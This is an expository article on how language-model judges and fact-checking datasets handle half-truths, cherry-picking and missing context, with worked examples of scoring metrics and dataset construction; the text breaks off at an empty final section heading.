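# Detecting cherry-picking and missing context with language-model judges

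## What half-truths are and why ordinary fact-checking passes them

A half-truth is a claim that is accurate but misleads because it omits important context. Politicians, advertisers and headline writers produce half-truths, and so does software that summarises medical consultations or answers questions from the web. Catching them has mostly required people who know a subject well enough to notice what a text leaves out. Researchers now use language models for part of this work, often with a search step that gathers evidence.

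*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) uses as its leading example a politician who says that unemployment has fallen to its lowest level in half a century, so our policies work. Official statistics confirm the record low, with a rate of 3.5%. But most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work without benefits or security. Labour force participation (the share of adults who work or look for work) also stayed low, and many people who had given up looking no longer counted as unemployed. A listener who learns this still believes the 3.5% figure but has much less reason to credit the policies.

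The politician also left out a third fact, that job growth was particularly strong in hospitality and retail. Tang and colleagues do not count that omission against the claim, because the fact has little effect on the claim's implied conclusion, meaning what the claim leads its reader to believe beyond what it states. (They call this the claim's "intent", but they do not mean motive.) They call the facts about part-time work and participation "critical hidden evidence", which is relevant evidence, absent from the claim, that would make the implied conclusion markedly less plausible. Every text omits nearly everything, so some test of this kind is needed to separate misleading omissions from the rest.

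### Four overlapping terms

A half-truth can leave its conclusion unstated. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) gave an invented example to the annotators of *AVERITEC*, a collection of 4,568 real claims that fact-checkers had investigated. The example claim was "Alice has never lost an election", and the evidence showed that Alice had only ever run unopposed. The claim is true, but readers infer from it that Alice is popular, even though she has never faced an opponent.

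Cherry-picking means presenting the evidence that favours one conclusion and leaving out the evidence against it. Jacobson (2018), in *The age of cherry-picking*, an article for the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, recalls a 2016 advertisement which said that Senator Richard Burr had voted no on the Violence Against Women Act. He had done so in 2012, but he had also voted to reauthorise the act on three other occasions over 13 years. The advertiser had four comparable votes to choose from and mentioned only the one that suited its case.

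Missing context is the broadest of the terms and covers any omitted fact that would change what a reader concludes, whether or not anyone left it out on purpose. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives the example of an article reporting that a city's spending on "administration" rose 20% in a year. The article omits that most of the increase came from reclassifying the budget category, which the reporter may not have known.

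A one-sided answer presents the case for only one side of a contested question. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI search tools, labels each statement in an answer as pro, con or neutral, and calls the answer one-sided unless it contains at least one pro and one con statement. Suppose someone asks whether cities should ban cars from their centres, and the answer lists cleaner air, safer streets and quieter evenings but doesn't mention deliveries or disabled visitors. That answer is one-sided even if each sentence in it is fair on its own. The rule is lenient, since one con statement among twenty pros is enough for an answer to pass.

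Every half-truth leaves out context, and cherry-picking is one common way to produce one. A plainly false claim can also lack context. The literature does not use these terms consistently. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, list "one-sidedness" and "argument by half-truth" as other names for cherry-picking. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* contains two definitions of "context bias", one about leaving out facts and the other about giving one side little space. Two detection scores for what looks like the same fault may therefore measure different things.

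The PolitiFact rating "Half True" can also mislead, because much of the research uses PolitiFact's labels, including PolitiFact-Hidden, the test set that Tang and colleagues built. An earlier PolitiFact definition reserved the rating for statements that are accurate but leave out important details or take things out of context. The current one says "partially accurate", which also covers statements that are partly wrong. PolitiFact was already using the rating that way in 2012. Adair (2012), in *Half-truths fill the air*, cites an Obama advertisement saying that Mitt Romney and Paul Ryan had both backed proposals to outlaw abortion even after rape or incest. The claim was right about Ryan and wrong about Romney, with no context missing, and PolitiFact rated it Half True.

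### Misleading without meaning to

Jaradat and colleagues define cherry-picking as deliberate selection. But a text alone rarely shows whether its writer knew better, and it misleads readers equally either way. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, regardless of the writer's state of mind or whether the individual statements are true. In Yi's example, a social-media post accurately reports changes in a poverty measure but invites readers to conclude that Donald Trump's policies reduced poverty and Joe Biden's raised it, giving too little attention to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes.

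An omission can mislead even when nobody intends it to. An AI scribe, a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, may leave out a patient's allergy and so mislead the next doctor who reads the note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three published audits of such notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

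Deliberately selecting evidence doesn't always mislead. It misleads when the reader takes the selection for all the evidence. A defence lawyer picks evidence on purpose but, as Jacobson points out, nobody objects, because the prosecutor presents the other side and a judge keeps the process fair.

The measured share of half-truths depends on the sample. Of the 2,052 cases in Yi's dataset with an assigned main mechanism, 17.6% are classed as omission or selective presentation. Another 24.8% are classed as "unsupported inference", which can also include accurate statements. The unemployment claim could fit either category. Adair counted 32% of PolitiFact's ratings of campaign advertisements as Half True in 2012, compared with 22% of all its national ratings. Both sets of figures come from claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate, so neither measures how common half-truths are in ordinary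 political speech.

### How the standard pipeline arrives at "true"

Most automated fact-checking follows a design that Vlachos and Riedel proposed in 2014 and that *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes in its mature form. The system first picks out a claim worth checking, usually one whose truth the public would want to know. It then retrieves evidence from a source that its builders trust, such as Wikipedia or search engine results. Finally, it compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported, refuted, or not enough information. Some systems add a written justification. A claim counts as true in this scheme if it coheres with the retrieved evidence. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the same steps and states their underlying assumption that the evidence documents are factual.

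An ordinary fact-checking system would label the unemployment claim "supported". It would take the checkable part, the statement about the rate, and search using the words of that statement. The search would return labour statistics that give 3.5% and a fifty-year low. It might also return an article on the growth of part-time work, but that article wouldn't affect the label because it neither confirms nor contradicts a statement about the unemployment rate. The label "not enough information" wouldn't apply either, because there is ample information about everything the statement asserts. The system doesn't search for facts that the claim leaves out, and it has no way to use one that the search happens to return.

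In the unemployment example, the politician says outright that the policies are working, and a careful checker could test that half of the sentence separately. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give their annotators a similar instruction. For a claim of the form "X happens because Y", they should label the causal link rather than X or Y. A pipeline built on such rules might well catch the unemployment claim, but it would still pass Alice's claim, which has no second half to test.

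Checking that a text stays on its subject does not help much either. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews (a headline with its picture), compared misleading headlines with their full context and found that a little over half had the same main frame, the angle from which the subject is presented. The topic stayed the same but the implication changed, most often because background was missing.

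Tang and colleagues also tested existing systems on 2,000 political claims, 406 of which carry a half-true label that merges PolitiFact's Mostly True and Half True. HiSS, which splits a claim into smaller claims and checks them one by one, labeled 37.9% of those 406 correctly. ProgramFC, which writes a small program of checking steps, labeled 6.9% correctly. A language model told to reason step by step got 63.8% right, but fewer than half of the claims it called half-true actually had that label. These runs used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are several generations old, and the systems may have labeled the half-true claims they missed as false rather than true. But the evidence in this test set comes from PolitiFact's own articles, in which a journalist had already explained the missing context. This suggests that systems miss half-truths when they judge the evidence, not only when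 they search for it.

### Model judges and how to score them

A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess a text and return a verdict or a score. In the clinical case, the judge reads the consultation transcript and the note, and flags problems. Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions should be especially hard for it to catch because they leave no text to point at. Jaradat and colleagues had run into the same difficulty in news. A program can measure exaggeration from an article's wording, but it can't detect a missing fact that way.

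Studies of such judges report their results in several ways, and the differences matter. In a hypothetical test, a judge gives a quality score to 200 texts: 100 with one real omission each, and 100 flawless versions of the same texts with the missing fact restored. It flags the texts that score too low. The counts below are invented.

| What happened | Count |
|---|---|
| Texts with an omission that the judge flags | 60 |
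| Texts with an omission that the judge passes | 40 |
| Flawless versions that the judge flags | 20 |
| Flawless versions that the judge passes | 80 |
| Pairs in which the flawed text gets the lower score | 55 |
| Pairs in which both texts get the same score | 30 |
| Pairs in which the flawed text gets the higher score | 15 |

The detection rate (also called recall or sensitivity) is the share of texts with a real omission that the judge flags. If it flags 60 of 100 such texts, the rate is 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of texts without an omission that the judge wrongly flags. If it flags 20 of 100 such texts, the rate is 20%. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

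Precision is the share of flagged texts that have the fault. The judge flagged 80 texts and was right about 60, so its precision is 75%. Precision depends heavily on how common the fault is. Half of these texts have an omission, but only 6.3% of claims in the AVeriTeC test set carry the label that covers cherry-picking and conflicting evidence. If only 60 of 1,000 texts had an omission, the judge, with the same error rates, would catch 36 of them and wrongly flag 188 of the other 940, and its precision would drop to 16%.

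F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate for one class. With a precision of 75% and a detection rate of 60%, F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. F1 penalizes doing well on one measure and badly on the other, but the penalty can be small. A judge that flagged all 200 texts would have a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%, and would also score 0.67.

Paired discrimination is how often a judge scores a flawed text below its own flawless version, counting ties as half. Here the judge scored the flawed text lower in 55 of 100 pairs and tied in 30, which gives 0.70, where chance is 0.5. This measure does not depend on the threshold for flagging a text, so it shows whether the judge reacts to the omission at all. But nobody who uses a judge in practice has the flawless version to compare with. A judge can rank most pairs correctly and still raise useless flags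 if its scores vary more from one text to the next than between two versions of the same text.

Kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the usual formula, (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a human rater decided which of the 200 texts have an omission. The judge and the human agree on 140 texts, 60 with an omission and 80 without, so Po is 0.70. The human says "omission" 50% of the time and the judge 40%. Two people answering at random at those rates would both say "omission" in 20% of cases and both say "none" in 30%, so Pe is 0.50 and kappa is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. The judge that flags everything has the same F1 but a kappa of 0.

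What counts as a good kappa varies with the task. In *Judge's Verdict*, human raters scoring the accuracy of answers reached an average kappa of 0.801 with one another. For verdicts on 100 AVeriTeC claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues report 0.619 between annotators, or 0.503 with a different version of the chance correction. A kappa of 0.5 would therefore look poor for a model judge on the first task but about normal on the second.

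Anyone considering relying on such a judge needs to know how accurate it is, how writers or other AI systems can game it, and whether it can replace human raters. A good score on the measures above shows only that the judge is accurate on texts like those in the test. The counting rule for one-sided answers, for example, can be gamed by adding a single perfunctory counter-argument. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared how three model judges and three human annotators scored legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other far more than the humans did (0.41 against 0.09 on a common agreement coefficient), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they judge as people do, although the humans disagreed so much that their average was also an unreliable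 benchmark.

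## Deciding which omissions count and building a test set

To measure how well a model judge catches omissions, researchers must first decide which texts contain one. This is harder than labelling falsehoods. Two people who look up an unemployment rate will nearly always agree on it, but they may well disagree about whether a politician should have mentioned part-time work. Researchers have mostly used three methods, which produce test sets that measure different things: they reuse professional fact-checkers' ratings, have annotators apply a label for mixed or selective evidence, or delete a fact from a complete text themselves.

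### Borrowing a fact-checker's rating

Tang and colleagues built PolitiFact-Hidden, a test set of 14,994 political claims and PolitiFact's articles about them. They merged PolitiFact's six ratings into three. They counted Mostly True as half-true because PolitiFact gives its top rating only to claims that are both accurate and complete, so a claim rated one step lower should be accurate but missing something.

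Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues had earlier divided PolitiFact's ratings differently in *Beware of deception* (2023). They used LIAR-PLUS, an older collection of more than 12,000 statements that PolitiFact had rated. They interpreted PolitiFact's definitions to mean that the rating then called Barely True (now Mostly False) also marks claims that hide information.

| PolitiFact rating | Tang and colleagues | Singamsetty and colleagues |
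|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| Mostly True | Half-true | True |
| Half True | Half-true | Half-true |
| Mostly False (formerly Barely True) | False | Half-true |
| False | False | False |
| Pants on Fire | False | False |

Singamsetty and colleagues report an F1 of 0.82, averaged over the three classes, for a small trained classifier. That score isn't comparable to any score on PolitiFact-Hidden, because "half-true" covers different claims in the two sets. Their classifier's task was also easier, because they gave it one or two sentences picked from PolitiFact's own explanation of the rating.

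Under either grouping, the label also covers faults other than omission, because it means that PolitiFact found a claim partly right. In one Half True claim in LIAR-PLUS, the Florida Democratic Party said in an advertisement that Governor Rick Scott had cut education to pay for tax breaks for "big, powerful, well-connected corporations". PolitiFact objected that many other businesses had benefited too, and that the link between the education cuts and the tax cuts was murky. The first objection could be read as missing context, but PolitiFact called it exaggeration, and the second is about a doubtful causal claim.

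The balance of labels also matters. Of the 2,000 test claims in PolitiFact-Hidden, 93 are true, 406 half-true and 1,501 false. A system that always answered "false" would be right on 75% of them. The most accurate existing system that Tang and colleagues tested was right on 78.3%, so overall accuracy is not very informative here. The 93 true claims are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely. If a judge wrongly flagged 10 of them, its measured rate would be 11%, but the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%. The test claims date from 2020 to 2025, a period that Tang and colleagues kept out of the training data. Half-true claims make up 20% of the test set, compared with 38% of the training set.

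Tang and colleagues added two further kinds of label, mostly using a language model, GPT-4o-mini. They first separated the factual background in each article from the closing section in which PolitiFact explains its ruling, because the ruling would give the answer away. The model then went through the background sentence by sentence, discarding irrelevant sentences and marking the others as presented (the claim states or implies them) or hidden (relevant, but absent from the claim). A program that measures how similar sentences are in meaning helped with borderline cases. People who inspected 50 of these labels agreed with 88% of them, though with such a small sample the true figure is probably somewhere between about 76% and 94%.

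The other added label is the claim's implied conclusion, which the model also wrote after reading the ruling. A filtering step then kept conclusions that were compatible with the claim, implied rather than stated, specific, and clearly worded. Two annotators checked 100 conclusions, and Tang and colleagues report agreement of 92.1% to 98.9% across the four criteria. But these percentages cover only the conclusions the model had approved, so they are closer to precision than to agreement and leave out any it rejected by mistake. On clear wording, the model approved 76 of the 100, and the annotators upheld 70 of those. None of the four criteria tests whether ordinary readers draw the conclusion, and the model wrote it after reading a journalist's explanation of what was misleading about the claim.

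PolitiFact-Hidden marks which facts a claim leaves out but not which of those facts matter. Its only human judgement of materiality is PolitiFact's rating, which applies to the whole claim. A judge that answers "half-true" because of a trivial missing fact scores the same as one that found the fact PolitiFact based its rating on.

### A label shared with conflicting evidence

In AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues added the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to the usual "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". Their annotators began with articles from 50 fact-checking organisations. One annotator extracted the claim and translated the organisation's verdict into one of the four labels. A second turned the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages published before the claim, and gave a verdict. A third, who did not see the article, gave a verdict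 based only on the questions and answers. If the second and third annotators disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if those two also disagreed, the team discarded the claim.

This procedure makes it likely that the recorded evidence is enough to reach the label. It also excludes the claims that people find hardest to judge, and half-truths are probably over-represented among those.

The label covers true but misleading claims, such as the one about Alice's unbeaten record in elections, and claims on which sources disagree. It also covers claims that ignore a recent change, such as "Alice is a strong supporter of industrial subsidies" when Alice supports them now but used to oppose them. If a claim covers a whole period but is false for part of it, however, the guidelines told annotators to choose "refuted". "Poland has had no terror attacks" was to be labeled this way because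 the evidence showed some after 2015.

Tang and colleagues object that the label mainly captures conflicting evidence, where some sources support a claim and others refute it, rather than omission. An AVeriTeC example that Xu (2026) cites in *Cherry-pick Override* supports this objection. The claim is "face masks cause hypoxia", a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. The claim contains some truth, but it isn't an accurate claim that leaves out context. Schlichtkrull and colleagues, however, expressly included accurate claims that mislead by leaving out context. The objection is therefore right about how the label works in practice, but not about what they intended it to cover. Because the label covers both kinds of claim, a judge could score respectably by noticing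 when sources disagree while missing every claim like Alice's.

The first automatic system for this data equated the two. It assigned the label whenever one answer supported the claim and another refuted it. Even with the annotators' own evidence, its precision for the label was only 10%, often because it misclassified an answer that merely added context to a true claim as a refutation.

The conflicting label is also rare, at 6.4% of the 3,068 training claims, or just under 200. Its reliability is unknown because, as Xu points out, Schlichtkrull and colleagues report annotator agreement only for all four labels together. If the 100 claims behind their kappa of 0.619 resembled the rest of the data, only six or seven carried the conflicting label. Their version of kappa assumes that four labels would produce 25% agreement by chance, so 0.619 corresponds to agreement on about 71 of the 100 claims.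 The annotators could have disagreed about every conflicting claim and still reached that kappa.

Xu set out to check the labels independently but did not complete the audit. In *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024), whose system came third in a contest on this data, found the conflicting label the hardest to predict. Their system's errors in general often coincided with noisy data or ambiguous fact-checks. Some of the judges' low scores on this label may therefore be due as much to problems with the labels as to the judges' mistakes.

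### Labels from social media

Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) through which volunteers attach explanations to posts, supplies far more labels. Note writers tick one or more reasons why the post may be misleading. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduces the form. The option closest to a half-truth is "a misrepresentation or missing important context", so the same box covers both a distorted quotation and an accurate statistic without its background.

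Other volunteers then rate the note, and an algorithm turns their ratings into a score. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) reports that a note marking a post as potentially misleading appears on the post once it scores 0.40 or more. The remaining notes are classed as unhelpful or as needing more ratings. This status describes the note, not the post, so a half-truth whose note got few ratings looks the same in the data as a harmless post with a pointless note that also got few.

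The raters' reasons are more informative. In *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a data set of about 105,000 posts, 31.3% of posts had only notes that were rated unhelpful. One of the most frequent reasons was that the note missed key points, which is a kind of omission label, but for the note rather than the post. Another was that the post didn't need a note. Volunteers therefore often disagree about whether there is anything to correct, and when the post is a suspected half-truth, they are disagreeing about whether the omission is material.

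The public archive has gaps too. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that X removes deleted posts and notes from it. The archive therefore lacks posts that their authors deleted after a note appeared.

Researchers have tended to use the notes as a general sign of misinformation. *Request a Note*, for example, groups misleading posts with notes together, whatever the reason given. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares 36,077 pairs of posts to find out whether a correction changes what people post later. Both posts in each pair had a note, but only one of the notes was displayed. Pooling all kinds of misleading post is reasonable for these questions. For testing a judge of omissions, it is better to use the tick-box to find candidates, which people would then have to relabel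 under a narrower definition.

### Planting omissions in a complete text

Annotators can look up what a text leaves out if a fuller version exists. *What's Left Unsaid?* checks news previews against the full article, while Jaradat and colleagues use other outlets' coverage of the same event. The results still depend on which cases are included. *What's Left Unsaid?* keeps only previews that a reader cannot properly interpret without knowing, for example, why something happened or how it will unfold, and drops simple announcements of dates and places. This selection provides many difficult cases, but it can't be used to measure how often a judge would wrongly flag an ordinary headline.

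In medicine, the fuller text is the transcript of the consultation. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published a benchmark of 500 pairs of clinical notes, built using transcripts. Each pair contains a correct note and a copy of it with one planted error.

Treating existing notes as the correct versions saves work, but those notes can have gaps of their own. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of simulated consultations against their transcripts, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common type in both. A single model did this audit to a strict standard, and the notes in one collection are terse by design, so the notes were not necessarily all unsafe, but using them as an answer key would penalise a judge for noticing real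 gaps.

Fox and colleagues therefore made their own key, which they call a fact sheet, for each consultation. A language model that saw only the transcript listed each fact that a complete note must contain, with a short verbatim quotation as proof. Three more model checks tested whether the transcript supported each item, whether the items mattered clinically, and whether anything had come from outside the transcript. Sheets with serious problems went through one revision. The team dropped those that still failed, unless deleting a few disputed items fixed them.

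They tested the method on consultations they had written themselves, with fact lists already attached. On the 27 whose new sheets passed the checks, the model recovered 646 of the 650 listed facts. It also listed more facts than the human authors had, an average of 42.4 per consultation against 24.1. A further pass kept only the "core" facts, whose omission would lead a competent clinician to consider the note deficient. This lowered the averages to between 24.8 and 32.6, depending on the source of the consultations. Even here, the omissions that can enter the benchmark depend on a model's judgment of which facts are material.

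Next they corrected the clinicians' notes to match the fact sheets, although 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check. They could then delete facts, but deleting one mention could leave another, because 32% of the 1,791 facts that the team located in the corrected notes appeared in more than one place. The benchmark therefore distinguishes three levels of trace that a deleted fact can leave in a note. Suppose a note records a penicillin allergy under the patient's history and mentions it again in the treatment plan.

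- After a complete removal, the allergy appears nowhere in the note.
- With a fragment trace, part of the original statement or something next to it survives, such as a remark that the patient reacts to some antibiotics.
- With a restatement trace, the entry under the patient's history is gone but the treatment plan still mentions the allergy in full.

Complete removals were the hardest to produce. Two models from different families checked each attempt, with a third call to settle disagreements, and accepted only 71 of 126. The most common problems were that the fact remained somewhere in the note or that the note no longer read naturally. Some attempts failed because the target was several facts, such as a patient's whole surgical history. Removals that deliberately left a trace were accepted more often (114 of 151). A test set made by deleting a sentence and assuming the fact is gone would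 therefore contain many wrong labels.

The 185 accepted removals and 113 omissions from an earlier version of the benchmark make 298 omission pairs. The other 202 pairs are controls, in which the flawed note contains an added or altered statement. The controls show whether a judge that misses omissions is weak overall or has particular trouble with absent facts. All the controls come from the earlier version, but most of the omissions are new, so differences in construction could account for part of any performance gap between the two groups. When Fox and colleagues repeated their main comparison with only the new omissions, the gap grew slightly.

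Planted omissions give the most certain labels of the three approaches, and because each flawed note has a correct version, researchers can measure paired discrimination. They are also artificial, since each flawed note has one planted error and a real note may have several. The label shows only that the note lacks a fact from the transcript, or the main statement of it, and a good, concise note leaves out many such facts. Fox and colleagues call this their main unresolved problem, because no independent clinicians have confirmed that the planted omissions are documentation failures. Fox and colleagues also work for a company that sells evaluation tools, though they have released the benchmark and the judges' prompts for others to check.

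### Agreeing on what matters

To separate serious omissions from trivial ones, Fox and colleagues graded facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. They first had two successive generations of one model family grade the same 171 points at which a scribe might go wrong, without written definitions of the grades. The models agreed on 66% of the points, but kappa was only 0.177. The disagreement was also lopsided, with one model grading as critical 37 of the 52 points that the other graded as supporting.

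Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric, a grading guide with definitions, examples and four questions to ask in order:

1. Would a competent doctor, or the next clinician to read the note, plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
2. Even if nothing changes today, does the error remove a safeguard or create a hidden risk? If so, it is critical.
3. Does it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting.
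4. Otherwise it is peripheral.

An omitted drug allergy, for example, is graded critical, while an omitted note that the patient lives alone is graded supporting unless immediate action depends on it. A grader torn between two grades takes the lower one.

With the rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 points. Not all of the rise can be attributed to the rubric, because the graders and items also changed. In a design closer to the original, kappa with the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is a smaller but still large improvement and a fairer measure of the rubric's effect.

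The rubric also increased the share of points that one model family called critical, from 51% to 64% of a set of 472. Consistent grades can still be too severe, so it matters whether clinicians agree with them. An independent clinician graded 12 findings from real AI-written notes without seeing the rubric grades, and matched 9 exactly. A physician on the research team matched 16 of another 20. Every mismatch was by a single grade, and the two doctors differed from the rubric grades in opposite directions. These results are encouraging, but 32 findings is a small sample. PolitiFact-Hidden and AVeriTeC offer no equivalent check for political claims, because their verdicts apply to whole claims and not to individual missing facts.

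### A rule for writing the standard

Tang and colleagues' test (does the fact undermine the implied conclusion?) suits claims that try to persuade. Fox and colleagues' test (would the reader act differently?) suits documents that people work from. A standard for a new test set can combine them:

> Count an omitted fact as a fault only if the agreed source establishes it, the text does not state it where its intended reader would look, and knowing it would make that reader act differently or find the text's implied conclusion much less plausible. If in doubt, do not count it.

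Anyone using this rule has to specify three things before labelling starts. The first is the source, such as a transcript, a full article or a fixed set of search results, because without one a grader can always think of something else the text might have mentioned. The second is the reader. Mentioning an allergy in the treatment plan may be enough for a doctor who reads the whole note, but not for a pharmacist who checks only the allergy section. The third is the implied conclusion, which someone should write down before seeing the evidence so that hindsight doesn't shape it.

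Graders should then judge one fact at a time, using a few worked examples of omissions that count as faults and omissions that don't. For instance, in the unemployment claim from the previous section, leaving out the growth of part-time work counts as a fault, but leaving out the strong hiring in hospitality does not. Falsehood and disagreement between sources need separate labels, so that graders don't put a claim like the one about face masks in the same class as Alice's.

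Two people should apply the standard to the same sample before anyone labels the full set. If omissions are rare, it is better to choose texts so that around half are suspected of one, because a random sample would contain too few. For example, 100 random claims from AVeriTeC would include about six with the relevant label. Agreement on the omission label should be reported separately. Texts on which the two people still disagree should stay in the set with both labels attached, because discarding them, as the AVeriTeC team did, makes the test easier than the judge's actual task.

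## Collecting the evidence a text may have left out

A reader can't tell from the sentence "Alice has never lost an election" that Alice ran unopposed. Neither can a model judge, so it needs a record of what the writer could have said before it can flag an omission. That record can come from four sources.

| Source of the missing facts | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A closed source document | The transcript behind a clinical note | Anything the source itself omits stays hidden |
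| Other accounts of the same event | Several outlets' reports of one vote in Congress | All of them may lack the same fact |
| Open web search | Labour statistics for the unemployment claim | Results tend to repeat the wording of the claim |
| The model's own memory | What a model learned in training about a senator's votes | It can be wrong, and it stops when training stops |

A closed source, such as a transcript, is the easiest to work with because it is finite. A judge can check it fact by fact, and the writer clearly had access to those facts. Most news reports and political claims are not based on such a document, so someone has to assemble the evidence, and the judge can only find omissions that this evidence reveals.

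### Comparing reports of the same event

When several outlets cover an event, each report shows what the others could have printed. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Filling the Blanks*, turn this idea into a method with four steps:

1. Group the reports by event. A program converts each report's headline and first paragraph into numbers that represent their wording and meaning, and groups reports whose numbers are close.
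2. Split all the reports on an event into sentences and pool them. The method treats each sentence as one fact.
3. Score each sentence. A model reads it alongside another outlet's report of the event and labels it important or unimportant.
4. List the important sentences that each report lacks. The program either measures similarity in meaning or asks a language model whether the report contains the information.

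In their notation, the missing set for report i is:

> cᵢ = {s ∈ Sₑ : f(s, d) = 1} − dᵢ

Sₑ is the pool of sentences about event e, and d is the other outlet's report, which serves as context. f(s, d) equals 1 if the model rates sentence s as important. Subtracting dᵢ, the report being examined, leaves the important sentences it lacks. Without the importance score, the method would list nearly everything that any other outlet printed.

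Jaradat and colleagues illustrate the idea with three reports about Donald Trump's plan to attend the Davos economic forum in January 2020. Reuters and Newsmax mentioned that he had attended once before. CNBC did not, which the researchers count as cherry-picking. But few readers would change their view of Trump or the forum if they learned this, so the omission would not be a fault under the rule proposed in the previous section. CNBC also reported that Trump was threatening tariffs on French champagne and cheese, which the other two left out. The method looks for facts that are important to an event, but a report can omit many such facts without misleading its readers.

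### What the Cherry scores mean

To train and test the scoring step, Jaradat and colleagues built a data set called Cherry. It has 3,346 examples from coverage of 82 controversial events by 41 outlets between December 2019 and January 2021. Each example consists of a sentence, another outlet's report of the same event, and a label for the sentence's importance.

One faculty member and nine doctoral students read a report from a relatively neutral outlet such as Reuters, then rated the importance of groups of near-identical sentences from the wider coverage. Every sentence in a group received the group's rating. Of the 3,346 examples, 2,175 are "very important" and 1,171 are "kind of important" or "not very important". In the main experiments, the unimportant class also includes another 61 examples that annotators marked as possibly incorrect or were unsure about.

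The paper gives these scores for models that Jaradat and colleagues trained on Cherry. BERT is a small language model from 2018, and Longformer is a similar model that can process longer texts.

| Model | Context it reads with the sentence | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 0.619 | 0.617 |
| BERT-base | 100 words of a neutral report | 0.846 | 0.870 |
| Longformer-large | 500 words of a neutral report | 0.897 | 0.887 |

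GPT-4o with ten worked examples in its prompt did best in the comparison, so the F1 "above 90%" in the paper's abstract is presumably its score. Most models did best with 400 to 500 words of context, which is about twelve paragraphs of a Reuters report. Programs designed to pick sentences for a summary did worse. They tend to select what many outlets repeat, but an important fact may appear in only one report.

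The F1 above 90% comes from a test that was easier than the real task. Jaradat and colleagues dropped every example on which fewer than 75% of the annotators agreed. A sentence rated by three people therefore stayed in only if they were unanimous, since a two-to-one split is 67% agreement. They do not report how many examples this removed. The main difficulty in the task is deciding whether a fact matters, and the filter removes the examples where people disagreed about that.

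The remaining examples are also imbalanced, with about 65% labelled important. A program that labelled every sentence important would have a precision of 65% and a detection rate of 100%, giving an F1 for the important class of 2 × 0.65 × 1 / (0.65 + 1), or 0.79.

That comparison assumes that the published F1 is for the important class. Jaradat and colleagues say they report macro-F1, the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, and on that measure the same program would score only 0.39. But with two classes, macro-F1 cannot exceed accuracy. BERT's F1 with 100 words of context (0.870) is higher than its accuracy (0.846), so at least that score must have been calculated another way.

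Accuracy is a more reliable measure. Longformer-large was wrong on 10.3% of the test examples, while labelling every example important would be wrong on about 36% if the test set has the same balance as the whole collection. The model has therefore learned something about sentences on which people agree. BERT without context was wrong on 38%, slightly worse than labelling every example important.

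It is less clear what the models learned from the context. The annotators had read a neutral report before rating the sentences, and the models saw the opening of such a report. News reports put the main facts first, so a model could score well by checking whether a sentence resembles that opening. This shortcut would fail on a fact that the neutral report also left out. When Jaradat and colleagues replaced the neutral report with a summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning report, the models performed comparably. Such a summary is useful because a neutral account may not exist, but the labels still came from people who had read one.

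The scores also drop when the models have to make finer distinctions. Longformer-large's accuracy fell to 0.728 when "very", "kind of" and "not very" important were three separate classes. The test set has about 500 sentences but fewer independent judgements, because near-identical sentences share a rating. The sentences probably come from only about a dozen events.

All these figures concern the importance score. To test the final lists, Jaradat and colleagues ran the method on 2,453 other events and checked whether outlets with a reputation for bias left out more of the important sentences. They did not compare the lists with omissions that people had identified. The correlation was 0.32 (p = 0.06) with one set of bias ratings and 0.28 (p = 0.10) with another, so neither was significant at the 5% level.

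Six outlets rated as left-biased lacked an average of 15.1 important sentences per event, and seven rated as right-biased lacked 8.9. Even the two rated as centrist lacked 8.4, and an event had only about 40 pooled sentences on average. Much of what the method counts as cherry-picking is therefore probably ordinary brevity. Some may also come from errors in the last step. Jaradat and colleagues warned in the 2024 version of the paper that a badly tuned similarity threshold can make the program miss a fact that a report expresses in different words.

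They also tried adding the missing sentences back. This raised the average similarity between biased and neutral reports from 0.619 to 0.695, where 1 means identical in meaning. Adding random sentences from the other outlets might also have raised it, but the paper gives no such comparison. Nine people judged the effect on balance directly by rating 30 of the amended reports. They found a modest improvement, scoring it 3.5 out of 5, where 3 meant no effect.

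### Using the gaps to detect misinformation

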